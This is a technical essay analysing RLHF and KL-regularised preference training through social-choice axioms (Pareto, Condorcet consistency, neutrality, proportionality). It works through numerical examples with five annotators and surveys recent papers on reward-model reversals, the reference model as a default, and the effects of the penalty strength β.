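Compared with w, w′ loses a little of the first feature and gains half as much of the second, so its reward is higher only if the second weight is more than twice the first. The comparisons between u, v and the other two outputs push the weights away from that ratio. The unanimous comparison pushes towards it, but only weakly, because w and w′ are so similar that their rewards are nearly equal under any moderate weights, and ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. Much larger weights would separate the pair, but they would also make the model confident in comparisons where 40%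 of annotators disagree with it, which would greatly increase the loss. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* compares this to a finite budget, with most of the influence going to comparisons that are common or involve very different outputs.

The same paper proves that the reversal can still happen with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters. For polynomials of degree d, the counterexample needs three annotators and d(d + 1) + 2 outputs, which is 8 outputs for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A polynomial of high enough degree can assign any rewards to a finite list of outputs, so flexibility does help when the list is fixed, but a language model can always write responses that aren't on the list.

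Changing the data helps more. With linear rewards, if the differences between the compared outputs all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, the fitted reward respects unanimous preferences, even on pairs that nobody compared, though it can still contradict the majority. A developer who draws both responses from the model's own samples has little control over those directions, so this result is more useful for choosing comparisons than for guaranteeing how a reward fitted to an existing dataset will behave.

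Ge and colleagues try two other repairs. The first takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting. Linear rewards then satisfy the majority axiom again, but they can still reverse a unanimous preference. Any rule that returns a linear reward and uses only the winner of each majority vote will reverse a unanimous preference for some electorate. The second repair is a rule that meets both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the outputs that some choice of weights could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests.

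That rule assumes that each annotator's ranking could itself come from a linear reward. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption. They add a separate correction, called slack, to each output's reward, and compute the smallest total slack that puts every unanimously preferred output ahead by a chosen margin, along with every majority-preferred output where no cycle prevents it. (They also note a wrong parameter value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which they say can be corrected without losing the theorem.) The slack exists only for outputs in the dataset, so the developer can deploy only the linear part, which may still break the axioms. A second version of their method penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset that records each annotator's labels, the linear reward from this version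 had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

### When one person labels each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if its reward fails so many majority axioms. They point out that developers usually collect only one label per comparison, so every recorded share P(y ≻ z) is 0 or 1, and an output's total win rate is the number of contests it won. Under the idealised fit, the reward therefore ranks outputs by contests won. This ranking puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and matches the majority's ranking if that exists.

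In this theorem, the Condorcet winner is the output that wins every recorded comparison, and a single annotator decides each comparison. Suppose a developer draws one of the five annotators at random, separately for each pair of a, b and c. The label favours a over b with probability 0.6, a over c with probability 0.6, and b over c always. Output a, which most annotators prefer to each alternative, wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, while b wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the other 24%, the labels form a cycle (a beats b, b beats c, c beats a), and all three outputs get the same reward although everyone prefers b to c. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can violate the Pareto condition in this setting.

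So this seems a weak explanation for RLHF's success, at least where annotators disagree. A reward model that shares parameters across prompts probably also pools single labels from different people on similar questions, which would restore something closer to the original shares. Xiao and colleagues call the good result largely incidental. They suggest that developers who collect several labels per pair may find it more principled to train on the majority vote. The resulting reward satisfies the Pareto condition and the majority axioms when each output can have its own score, but they say the method's main limitation is that it needs many more annotators and much more data.

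| Reward model | Labels | Pareto | Pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score for each output | All annotators' votes | Meets | Fails |
| Any score for each output | One annotator per pair | Fails | Meets, for the recorded labels |
| Any score for each output | Majority vote on each pair | Meets | Meets |
| Linear | All annotators' votes | Fails | Fails |
| Linear | Majority vote on each pair | Fails | Meets |
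| Linear | All votes, evenly spread comparisons | Meets | Fails |
| Polynomial of fixed degree | All annotators' votes | Fails | Fails |

### What the policy inherits

By the closed form, training multiplies the reference model's odds of y against z by exp((r(y) − r(z))/β). For every positive β, this factor is greater than 1 if and only if r(y) is greater than r(z). Ranking responses by π/π_ref therefore gives the same order as ranking them by reward, so the ranking by π/π_ref satisfies a ranking axiom if and only if the reward does.

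The reversal of w and w′ therefore reaches the policy, but at β = 1 it lowers the odds of w′ against w by only about 0.12%, which no user would notice. The effect can be larger. If w′ has features (−1, 0.5), everyone still prefers it to w. If the comparison pool also contains a great many near-copies of u, v and w, the unanimous comparisons hardly affect the fit, and the reward of w′ falls to about 0.27 below that of w. Training then cuts the odds of w′ against w by about a quarter.

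For any threshold t, training also never lowers the probability that the user receives an output with a reward of at least t. Training multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(r/β)/Z, which increases with r. If this factor is at least 1 at r = t, it is at least 1 for every output with a higher reward, so the outputs at or above the threshold keep or gain probability. If the factor is below 1 at r = t, every output with a lower reward loses probability, and the outputs at or above the threshold gain it.

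Training never lowers the probability of the output with the highest reward, and never raises the probability of the output with the lowest. The probabilities of outputs in between can rise or fall. Output a has a higher reward than c, but training lowers a's probability from 0.600 to 0.579 because b takes probability from a.

### How much probability a dominated output keeps

A reward that respects unanimity doesn't guarantee an ex post efficient policy, because a policy with finite rewards never reduces a dominated output's probability to zero. The odds formula shows how much probability such an output can keep.

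Suppose everyone prefers y to z, and call their odds after training ω:

ω = π(z)/π(y) = [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)] · exp(−(r(y) − r(z))/β)

The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so

π(z) ≤ ω/(1 + ω)

The reference odds of c against b are 0.1/0.3, or one third. The reward gap is 0.305 + 1.241 = 1.546, and exp(−1.546) is about 0.213, so the policy's odds at β = 1 are 0.071. The bound limits c's probability to 6.6%, but its actual probability is 0.393 × 0.071, or 2.8%. The bound is loose because it leaves out a, which has more than half of the probability.

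A tighter bound uses the average reward of the reference model's outputs, r̄. Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so

π(z) ≤ π_ref(z) · exp((r(z) − r̄)/β)

Here r̄ is about −0.033, and the bound on c is 3.0%. The bound is useful only for outputs whose reward is below the reference model's average. A dominated output can be above that average if the reference model mostly writes something worse.

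Both bounds depend on the reward gap, and unanimity guarantees only a small one. Suppose annotators compare m outputs, with every pair compared equally often, and everyone prefers y to z. Let g be the fitted gap r(y) − r(z). The fit matches each output's total win rate, and y's total exceeds z's by at least 1, because y beats z on every ballot and does at least as well against every other output. The fitted win rates must produce the same difference. The logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4, so each of the m − 2 other outputs contributes at most g/4 to it, and the contest between y and z contributes at most g/2. Together these come to at most mg/4, which means that

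g ≥ 4/m

With three outputs, the guaranteed gap is 1.33, and the fitted gap between b and c is 1.546. With a hundred outputs, the guaranteed gap is only 0.04, and some electorates come very close to it. Suppose half the annotators rank y first, z second, and the other 98 outputs below them. The other half rank those 98 outputs first, in reverse order, followed by y and then z. Every contest is then a tie except the one between y and z, which y wins unanimously. The fitted gap is about 0.04, so the reward ranking fully passes the test, but training at β = 1 raises the odds of y against z by only about 4%.

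The probability left on dominated outputs can also add up. Suppose everyone prefers y to each output in a set, each of those outputs has a reward at least 1.546 lower than y's, and the reference model produces something from the set 99 times as often as it produces y. At β = 1, the trained model can still produce something from the set 21 times as often as y, so a user would see one of those outputs about 95% of the time even though the reward ranks y first. The bound approaches zero only as β approaches zero or as the reward gap grows without limit, for example when every annotator ranks z last.

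### Equal rankings, unequal policies

Two reward functions can rank the outputs identically and produce policies that fall on opposite sides of a test. The standard fit and a fit with a penalty on large rewards, for example, give the same ranking. Suppose the developer fits a reward to the five annotators, counting each pair once, and adds half the sum of the squared rewards to the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result ensures that the order still follows the Borda score. With a's reward set to zero in both cases, β = 1 and the same reference model, the rewards and policies are:

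| | Reward of b | Reward of c | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty on reward size | 0.305 | −1.241 | 0.579 | 0.393 | 0.028 |
| Penalty on reward size | 0.115 | −0.462 | 0.600 | 0.337 | 0.063 |

Both rewards rank the outputs b, a, c, so both pass or both fail any axiom that depends only on the ranking. But if a test allowed a dominated output at most 5% probability, the first policy would pass and the second would fail, so a proof about the ranking alone cannot determine whether a policy passes. Halpern and colleagues point out that when the KL penalty is weak, training can turn small reward gaps into large shifts in probability, so errors that look minor in the reward can become serious in the policy.

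This also limits the value of the repairs for linear rewards. Ge and colleagues' rule produces a ranking, and any weights that induce it will do. Doubling the weights leaves the ranking unchanged but moves the policy further from the reference model, so a developer who uses the rule still has to choose the size of the rewards some other way. The margin in Nasipuri and colleagues' method does control the size of the reward gaps. If every unanimous pair has a margin of η, training multiplies the odds in favor of the preferred output by at least exp(η/β), as long as the policy trains on the reward with its slack included. But they guarantee that the total slack stays below a constant, regardless of the number of outputs m, only for margins that shrink in proportion to 1/m². With a hundred outputs, a margin of 1/m² = 0.0001 would change the odds by 0.01% at β = 1.

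A policy can also satisfy a version of an axiom that its reward fails. In the five-person electorate, the reward puts b first, but the policy gives the most probability to a, the Condorcet winner, because of the reference model. Any reference model that favoured a over b by more than 1.36 to 1 would have produced the same result.

Changing either the reference model or the size of the majority can change whether the policy passes the axiom. With a reference model that gives all three outputs equal probability, the policy gives a 0.378, b 0.513 and c 0.109. With the original reference model, suppose instead that 51% of annotators rank the outputs a, b, c and 49% rank them b, c, a. Output a is still the Condorcet winner and the reward ranking is still b, a, c, but b's reward lead over a grows from 0.305 to 0.710. A lead of 0.710 multiplies the odds of b over a by 2.03, just enough to outweigh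 the reference model's higher probability for a, and the policy gives b 0.486 and a 0.478.

A policy can also violate unanimous preferences even when the reward respects them. Kim and colleagues' weaker condition requires a unanimously preferred output to get at least as much probability as the one it dominates. At β = 1 the policy meets this condition for b and c, but it would produce c more often than b if the reference model were more than 4.7 times as likely to write c as b.

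The same problem affects some axioms designed for probabilities. Xiao and colleagues propose that if the annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the odds between two outputs should equal the odds that an annotator prefers one to the other. They prove that RLHF satisfies this axiom, which they call preference matching, for the distribution in which each output's probability is proportional to exp(r). That distribution is the KL-penalised policy only if the reference model is uniform and β is 1. Suppose there are two outputs and 60% of annotators prefer the first, so preference matching requires a 60–40 split. If the reference model already favours the first output by two to one, the policy at β = 1 produces it 75% of the time.

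### Relaxing ex post efficiency

In an election with five candidates, it is reasonable to require that a dominated candidate never win, because a rule can exclude one without any drawback. The requirement is poorly suited to a language model, partly because sampling gives almost every string some probability. In addition, most long responses could be improved by an edit that every annotator would welcome, such as fixing a typo or cutting a repeated sentence, so almost every response, including most good ones, is dominated by some other possible response. A policy that met the strict axiom over all possible text could produce only responses that no edit would improve in every annotator's view.

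Brandt and colleagues relax the axiom by letting each dominated output have a small probability. For a language model, a cap on each output's probability is too easy to meet. If the reference model's probability for c were split evenly among a hundred wordings with the same reward as c, each would get about 0.03% instead of 2.8%, and users would see the same bad answer just as often. A cap on the total probability of dominated outputs avoids this, but almost every response is dominated, so nearly every model would exceed it. The tester has to limit the test to a list of clearly bad outputs, or count an output as dominated only if the alternative is much better. Even then, a model can pass without learning anything from the annotators. The reference model gives c a probability of 10%, so it meets a 10% cap before any preference training.

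Another version compares the policy with its reference model and requires training to raise the odds of y against z whenever everyone prefers y to z. By the odds formula, the policy meets this condition exactly when the reward meets the Pareto condition. Under the idealised fit, the condition therefore holds at every β and for any reference model, while a policy trained on the linear reward that puts w′ below w fails it at every β. A small edit that everyone prefers causes no difficulty, because training only has to raise the odds of the edited version, and the model can keep producing the original. A developer can test a given pair of responses by computing the probability of each under both models and comparing the odds.

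This version is weak because a policy passes with any increase in the odds of the better output. The policy that raises those odds by 4% after a unanimous vote passes. So does the policy that produces the worse outputs 21 times as often as the better one, because the reference model produced them 99 times as often.

A stricter version would require training to multiply the odds by at least some factor k. In the five-person electorate, training multiplies the odds of b against c by 4.7, so the policy meets any k up to 4.7. But no fixed k above 1 works for every electorate, because the reward gap between two outputs can be as small as about 4/m. Training then multiplies the odds by only about exp(4/(mβ)), which falls below any such k when there are enough outputs. A developer could lower k as the number of outputs compared grows, but then a unanimous preference would count for less whenever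 annotators compared more outputs.

A cap on probability measures what reaches users, so it is the more useful test for a model that a company is about to release. The comparison with the reference model measures the effect of the annotators' agreement, which makes it better for judging a training method, particularly one that will be used with many different reference models.

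## What does the reference model do as a default?

The reference model's probabilities come from training on a huge body of text and then on example answers, without anyone being asked whether output a was better than output b. Preference training only multiplies the reference model's odds, so those odds stay the same wherever the annotators' opinions cancel out. Suppose the reference model gives a 60%, b 30% and c 10%, and six annotators each hold a different one of the six possible rankings. Every pairwise contest is then a tie, all three rewards are equal, and the trained policy keeps the same probabilities at every β.

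This makes the reference model a status quo, like a law that stays in force when the vote to amend it is a tie. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons a developer might want one: a model of people's preferences is more accurate for the kind of response that the reference model produces, and the developer may need to stay close to a model that it already trusts to be safe. Those are good reasons to change the model cautiously, but neither implies that a should appear twice as often as b.

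### Which axioms a default breaks

A fixed reference model breaks neutrality, the requirement that renaming the outputs changes the result only by the same renaming. If we swap a and b on every ballot of the five-person electorate, three annotators rank the outputs b, a, c and two rank them a, c, b. A neutral rule would also swap the two probabilities, giving a 0.393 and b 0.579. The rewards do swap, but the policy at β = 1 becomes 0.712 for a, 0.263 for b and 0.025 for c, because a now has the highest reward and is also more probable than b under the reference model.

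If we swap two outputs in both the ballots and the reference model, the policy's probabilities for them swap exactly. The formula is the same for every output, so neutrality fails only because the reference model stays fixed and isn't uniform.

With two outputs, the one the reference model is less likely to write needs a supermajority of votes to become the policy's more likely output. The fitted reward gap is the logarithm of the vote odds, so at β = 1 the policy's odds are the vote odds times the reference odds. If the reference model is twice as likely to write a as b, the policy is more likely to write b only if b gets more than two-thirds of the votes. For other values of β, the share p who prefer b must satisfy p/(1 − p) > 2^β, so p must exceed about 59% at β = 0.5 and 80% at β = 2.

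Changing the penalty doesn't remove the advantage the reference model gives some outputs. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines the f-divergences, a family of distance measures that includes KL. With any of them as the penalty, the policy's odds between two outputs still contain the reference model's odds as a factor.

Anonymity survives, because the reference model is the same whoever fills in which ballot.

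The milder version of non-imposition, under which every output must be able to become the most likely one, gets harder to meet as β grows. c needs a reward lead of β·log 6 over a, so its required predicted win rate rises from 6 in 7 at β = 1 to 36 in 37 at β = 2 and 7,776 in 7,777 at β = 5. If the rewards have no limit, a lopsided enough electorate can still give c the lead it needs.

If the loss counts each pair of outputs once and includes a penalty of half the sum of the squared rewards, c can no longer become more likely than a at β = 1. To do so, its fitted reward would have to exceed a's by more than 1.79, but the largest lead any electorate gives it is 1.18, when all five annotators rank the outputs c, b, a. The policy is then 0.409 for a, 0.369 for b and 0.222 for c, so users most often see the output that every annotator ranks last.

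As β → ∞, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every finite reward, and the policy approaches the reference model whatever the annotators prefer. For the original five annotators at β = 10, the policy's probabilities are already 0.601, 0.310 and 0.089. In the limit only one lottery is possible, so non-imposition fails completely.

### The reference probability as a bonus

The training objective can be rearranged so that the reference model appears inside the reward. Writing out the KL penalty and collecting terms gives

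Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) + β·log π_ref(y)] + β · H(π), where H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) · log π(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability. Training with a KL penalty is therefore the same as training on an adjusted reward with a premium on variety. The adjustment gives each output a bonus of β·log π_ref(y). The bonuses are all negative, because probabilities are below 1, but only the differences between them matter. At β = 1 they are:

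| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward r | 0 | 0.305 | −1.241 |
| Bonus β·log π_ref | −0.511 | −1.204 | −2.303 |
| Sum | −0.511 | −0.899 | −3.544 |

Output a's bonus exceeds b's by log 2, about 0.693, which outweighs b's reward lead and makes a the policy's most likely output.

The bonus doesn't lose influence when more annotators with the same mix of opinions vote. If 5,000 annotators held opinions in the same proportions as the five, the win rates and therefore the rewards would be the same, and the reference model would tip the result towards a by the same amount. A batch of earlier votes would lose influence as more annotators voted, so the bonus doesn't act like one, even though the closed form multiplies a prior probability by a factor for the evidence and rescales, as Bayes' rule does.

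With two outputs and β = 1, the reference model acts more like extra ballots for the annotators who agree with it than like a fixed batch of earlier votes. Suppose it is twice as likely to write a as b. If three of five annotators prefer a, the vote odds of 3 to 2 become 6 to 2, as if each of the three had voted twice. If only one annotator prefers a, the reference model adds one vote, and if four do, it adds four. A fixed batch would add the same number each time. The comparison to extra ballots fails with three or more outputs, because extra ballots would change the fitted rewards of all the outputs, while the reference model does not change them.

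The bonus also doesn't measure anybody's opinion. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long responses are usually much less probable than short ones. If each additional token has a probability of about 0.7, a response twenty tokens longer has a bonus about 7 lower at β = 1, which divides its odds by more than a thousand. Xiao and colleagues drew two responses from the reference model for each prompt in a dataset and computed how the reference model's probability split between them. The split was very often close to all or nothing, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even. They suspect differences in length but say the exact cause is unclear.

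They call the result preference collapse. To fix it, they keep only the entropy term of the KL penalty, which amounts to using a uniform reference model. On its own this doesn't produce natural text, so they drop the reference model only where it gives a probability above some threshold. With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the best threshold they tried reduced the mismatch between the policy's odds and the reward model's, by their measure, from 2.23 to 1.57, and the average response more than doubled in length. Much of the mismatch remained, so this seems to be only a partial fix.

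### Does everyone do at least as well as under the default?

On one measure, training can't make things worse. The reference model is itself one of the policies that training could choose, and its KL penalty is zero. Since π* is the best policy, it must score at least as high:

Σ_y π*(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ Σ_y π_ref(y)·r(y)

The expected reward under π* is higher than under the reference model by at least β·KL(π* ‖ π_ref), which is never negative. For the five annotators at β = 1, expected reward rises from −0.033 to 0.085, a gain of 0.118, of which 0.050 is guaranteed.

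The proof works for any reward function, even one that reverses a unanimous preference, so it is only as reassuring as the reward. The fitted reward is also not any annotator's own utility. To see how individuals fare, I give each annotator a utility of 1 for her first choice, 0.5 for her second and 0 for her third. The majority below are the three who rank the outputs a, b, c, and the minority are the two who rank them b, c, a.

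| | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | Utility, majority | Utility, minority | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.750 | 0.350 | 0.590 |
| Policy, β = 1 | 0.579 | 0.393 | 0.028 | 0.776 | 0.407 | 0.628 |
| Policy, β = 0.25 | 0.371 | 0.629 | 0.0004 | 0.685 | 0.629 | 0.663 |

At β = 1 both groups gain. Most of b's new probability comes from c, which the majority like least. At β = 0.25 c has almost no probability left to lose, so b's gain comes mostly from a, and the majority end up worse off than under the reference model. The majority are worse off for any β below about 0.46.

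The gain at β = 1 depends on the utilities. Training lowers the probability of a, the majority's favourite, by about 0.021 and raises the probability of b by about 0.093. An annotator in the majority who values b at less than about 0.22 is worse off. The minority gain on any utility scale that fits their ranking, because they get b more often and a less often.

The average in the last column rises throughout because the utilities are evenly spaced. With values of 1, 0.5 and 0, an output's average utility equals its Borda score, so moving probability towards higher rewards can only raise the average. If the majority value b at 0.1 instead, the average is lower for the β = 0.25 policy (0.512) than for the reference model (0.518).

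*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves a related result for rewards that combine several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with fixed weights. When the KL penalty is weak enough, the policy concentrates on the outputs that are best under those weights, and anyone whose own weights favour a different output gets less than the best she could have had. That result compares each person's outcome with her ideal, and at least one person must fall short of her ideal when people disagree. The comparison here is with the default, and nobody in the five-person electorate has to do worse than that.

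In John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, the disagreement point is the set of utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. The theory allows only agreements that leave each party at least that well off, and among these it selects the one with the largest product of the parties' gains. If the reference model is the disagreement point, any lottery that never returns c and returns b between 35% and 50% of the time leaves all five annotators at least as well off as the reference model does. The product of their five gains is largest at 59% a and 41% b, where the majority get 0.795 and the minority 0.410.

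The β = 1 policy happens to come close to this, but the β = 0.25 policy is well outside the allowed range. The KL penalty depends only on how the policy moves probability away from the reference model, not on who gains or loses, so a move from a to b gets the same penalty whether the majority mind a little or a lot. A developer who wanted to satisfy Nash's condition would need to know each annotator's utilities, which pairwise choices don't reveal.

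The penalty limits how much anyone can lose, but it protects them much less than a veto would. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that nobody's expected utility can fall by more than the square root of half the KL divergence. The β = 0.25 policy has a KL divergence of 0.284, so the limit is 0.377, while the majority's actual loss is 0.065.

### When the reference model also writes the comparisons

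The rewards so far assume that annotators compare every pair of outputs equally often. In the standard pipeline that Xiao et al. (2024) describe, the instruction-tuned model writes both responses in each comparison and also serves as the reference model. Its probabilities therefore determine how often each pair of outputs is compared, and the Borda score depends on those frequencies.

In a pool of 60% a, 30% b and 10% c, where a has the highest Borda score, the Bradley–Terry fit gives rewards of 0 for a, −0.205 for b and −1.082 for c. At β = 1 the policy becomes 0.683, 0.278 and 0.039. The reference model's lean towards a now affects the policy twice, through the bonus and through the reward. This time the minority loses, with its expected utility dropping from 0.350 under the default to 0.298.

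Lowering the penalty weight β shrinks the bonus but doesn't change the reward. At β = 0.25, the policy trained on comparisons from this pool returns *a* 82% of the time, compared with 37% when all pairs are equally common. So a developer can't remove the reference model's influence just by lowering β.

Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted reward depends on which policy wrote the compared responses whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce all the preferences. Their proof uses the fact that the fit always matches each output's average win rate against the pool. Suppose the fit gets one pair wrong, as when the fit to equally common pairs predicts that b beats a 57.6% of the time and the true rate is 40%. If a becomes more common in the pool, that error has more weight in b's average. The old rewards then no longer match the average, so the fit has to change.

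They point out that a developer who collects comparisons in several rounds therefore has to relearn the reward each time. Suppose the first round compares all pairs equally often, so that b has the highest reward, and the β = 1 policy then generates the responses for the second round. Output c makes up only 2.8% of these responses, far below the fifth it would need to make up for b to have the highest Borda score, so output a ranks first in the second round.

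One reason to draw opponents from the reference model is that the policy will mostly be choosing between responses that the reference model often writes. In the five-person electorate, this pool gives the highest reward to a, the Condorcet winner. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much can go wrong when the pool and the reference model are very different.

A numerical version of their construction has three outputs, x, y and z. Ninety-seven percent of annotators assign utility 1 to z, 0.2 to x and 0 to y, and the other 3% assign 1 to y and 0 to x and z. An annotator chooses one output over another with probability σ(5 · the difference in utility). Output x wins about 71% of its direct comparisons with y. But against z, y wins 3.6% of the time and x only 3.2%, because the few annotators who like y choose it almost every time.

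If z makes up 99% of the comparison pool, comparisons with z dominate the fit, and y gets a higher reward than x. This is harmful only if the policy can't return z, which has by far the highest reward. Suppose the reference model almost never writes z and writes x and y equally often. The policy then has to choose between x and y, and with a weak enough penalty it nearly always returns y, even though y has an average utility of 0.03 and x has 0.19.

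Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the policy's average utility can grow exponentially with the sharpness of the annotators' choices (5 in this example). Without a limit on the distance from the reference model, the ratio grows at most with the square of the sharpness. They leave open how large it can get when the comparison pool and the reference model are the same, so nobody yet knows whether the usual practice avoids the problem.

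### Counting paraphrases

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, and the reference model determines how much the number of wordings matters. Suppose b is split into two wordings, b and b′, each with a reward of 0.305, and the other rewards stay fixed. If the reference model's 30% for b divides into 20% and 10%, the policy at β = 1 gives the two wordings 26.2% and 13.1%, which add up to the same 39.3% as before. In general, the policy's total probability for a group of wordings with equal reward r is the group's total reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z, so it doesn't depend on how the reference probability is divided within the group.

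In the earlier example, adding a paraphrase of b cut a's probability from 0.596 to 0.424 because the paraphrase was given as much reference probability as b, which doubled their group's total. A real reference model spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible text, so the group's total already includes the probability of each wording. Listing another wording doesn't increase it.

A uniform reference model behaves differently because it gives every listed output the same probability. When a, b and c each have a reference probability of one-third, the policy returns b 51% of the time. If b is split into two wordings, each of the four outputs has a reference probability of one-quarter, the total for b rises to 68%, and a falls from 38% to 25%. With ten wordings, the total for b is 91%.

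Neutrality also requires a uniform reference model, so a developer who treats all strings alike gives an advantage to whichever answer has the most wordings. Any remedy that replaces the KL penalty with entropy has the same problem. Satisfying neutrality without giving that advantage would take a reference model that assigns the same total probability to each distinct answer, and someone would have to decide which strings count as the same answer. Maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats in expected majority margin, avoid the problem for exact copies without a reference model, through a property that *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) calls composition consistency.

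Paraphrases can also change the rewards. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each response in the comparison pool by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it, so near-copies split one weight. The result depends on how the developer measures closeness.

Drawing the comparisons from the reference model does much the same thing without a measure of closeness, at least for wordings that annotators like equally well. If b and b′ split b's 30% of the pool, every output is still compared with some wording of b 30% of the time and wins as often as before, so the fitted rewards stay the same. The number of copies therefore makes no difference, whereas four copies of b lowered its Borda score below a's in a pool where all pairs were equally common.

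## What does the strength of the KL penalty buy, and what does it cost?

Lowering β gives the annotators' preferences more weight relative to the reference model. For the five annotators, this brings the policy closer to satisfying only some of the social-choice axioms. As β falls, the policy follows the fitted reward more closely, and that reward ranks b above the Condorcet winner, a.

### The five annotators as β falls

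Only β varies in the table. The fitted rewards stay at 0 for a, 0.305 for b and −1.241 for c, and the reference model's probabilities stay at 60%, 30% and 10%. The fifth column divides the policy's probabilities for a and b by the shares of annotators who rank them first (60% and 40%) and gives the lower ratio. The last column gives a's probability after one of the three majority annotators falsely reports the ranking a, c, b.

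| β | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | Lowest ratio to first-choice share | π(a) after one lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.579 | 0.393 | 0.028 | 0.97 | 0.636 |
| 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.476 | 0.007 | 0.86 | 0.653 |
| 0.25 | 0.371 | 0.629 | 0.0004 | 0.62 | 0.664 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | below 0.000001 | 0.14 | 0.667 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 cuts the probability of the dominated output c by three-quarters, so the policy moves closer to ex post efficiency. It also moves closer to SD-efficiency, because everyone would prefer to shift c's probability to b, and that shift now involves less than 1% of responses. Output a is still the most likely, but its lead over b shrinks from 19 percentage points to 4.

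That lead disappears at a β of about 0.44, where b's higher reward cancels the reference model's two-to-one preference for a. At β = 0.25 the policy is ex post efficient for most practical purposes, with c appearing about four times in ten thousand responses, but it no longer meets even the weak majority condition that the Condorcet winner be the most likely output. It is also far from proportional, since 60% of annotators rank a first but users see it only 37% of the time.

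A weaker KL penalty also increases the incentive to lie. The false ballot raises a's probability by about 6 points at β = 1 and by 29 at β = 0.25. An annotator who values a at 1 and c at 0 gains from the lie at β = 1 only if she values b below 0.76, but at β = 0.25 she gains if she values b below about 0.99.

As β approaches 0, the policy always returns b. Ex post efficiency and SD-efficiency then hold exactly whenever a single output has the highest Borda score. That output has the highest average utility on a scale that fits every annotator's ranking, so no other lottery can be better for one annotator and at least as good for the rest. Neutrality also holds, except that the split between outputs tied for first place still depends on the reference model. Condorcet consistency, proportionality and strategy-proofness all fail.

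A larger β helps *a* only because this reference model favours *a*. That fits a more general result in *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, which proves that the Borda count still fails key axioms after regularisation, although a penalty improves the axiomatic properties of maximal lotteries.

### Matching the annotators' split

Some researchers think that neither a nor b should win outright, and that the policy's shares should mirror the annotators'. With two outputs and a uniform reference model, this happens at β = 1. The fitted reward gap is the logarithm of the vote odds, so if a share p of annotators prefer y to z, the closed form gives

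π(y)/π(z) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

A 60:40 split among annotators produces a 60:40 policy at β = 1. At β = 0.5 the policy is 69:31, and at β = 0.1 it is about 98:2, because the vote odds of 1.5 are raised to the tenth power.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the same formula with a general reference model. They report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, an 80:20 split becomes 99.9999% or more for the majority's output. A real model won't fully reach this lopsided target if training stops early, but more training makes the problem worse by moving the model closer to it.

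Whether this is a problem depends on why the annotators disagree. If 60% like one style of poem and 40% another, a policy that writes the first style 98% of the time ignores a large minority. But suppose one answer is correct and each annotator recognises it 60% of the time. Then the 98:2 policy is right 98% of the time, while a policy that matches the annotators is right only 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept this. They note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they trained on, that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to noise, and that exaggerating the majority can then correct noisy labels, as a majority vote would. Xiao and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on preference collapse, likewise want matching only for prompts without a single correct answer.

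Xiao and colleagues look for a training objective whose best policy is the matching policy, which has probabilities proportional to exp(r). They replace the KL penalty with an unknown function R(π(y)) added to the reward. Requiring the matching policy to be optimal gives a differential equation for R, whose only solution is −log π(y), up to terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π(y) is the entropy, so the objective must include entropy with a weight of exactly 1.

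A policy that matches the reward model doesn't always match the annotators, though. For the five annotators, a uniform reference model at β = 1 gives the policy that matches the reward model. That policy produces a only 38% of the time and c 11% of the time, although three of the five annotators rank a first and none rank c first. The two kinds of matching agree when there are only two outputs, but with three or more, the Bradley–Terry model may misrepresent the votes, and the policy then reproduces the error.

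The entropy term alone doesn't produce natural text, so Xiao and colleagues keep the reference model for responses whose reference probability is below a threshold. Without that safeguard, OPT-1.3B, a small language model, had a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity measures how improbable each word is under a model, and values this high mean gibberish. To measure how well the full method matches preferences, they took two responses to each test prompt and calculated the average KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's division of probability between them.

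By this measure, the 2024 method's largest improvements among the settings tested came at different values of β for the two models. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the mismatch by 29% at β = 1 but by only 13%, from 1.53 to 1.33, at β = 0.1. On OPT-1.3B, it reduced the mismatch by 41%, from 1.16 to 0.68, at β = 0.1 and by 24% at β = 1. The experiments also divide the reward by β before computing the target, so a run at β = 0.1 tests whether the policy matches an already exaggerated split.

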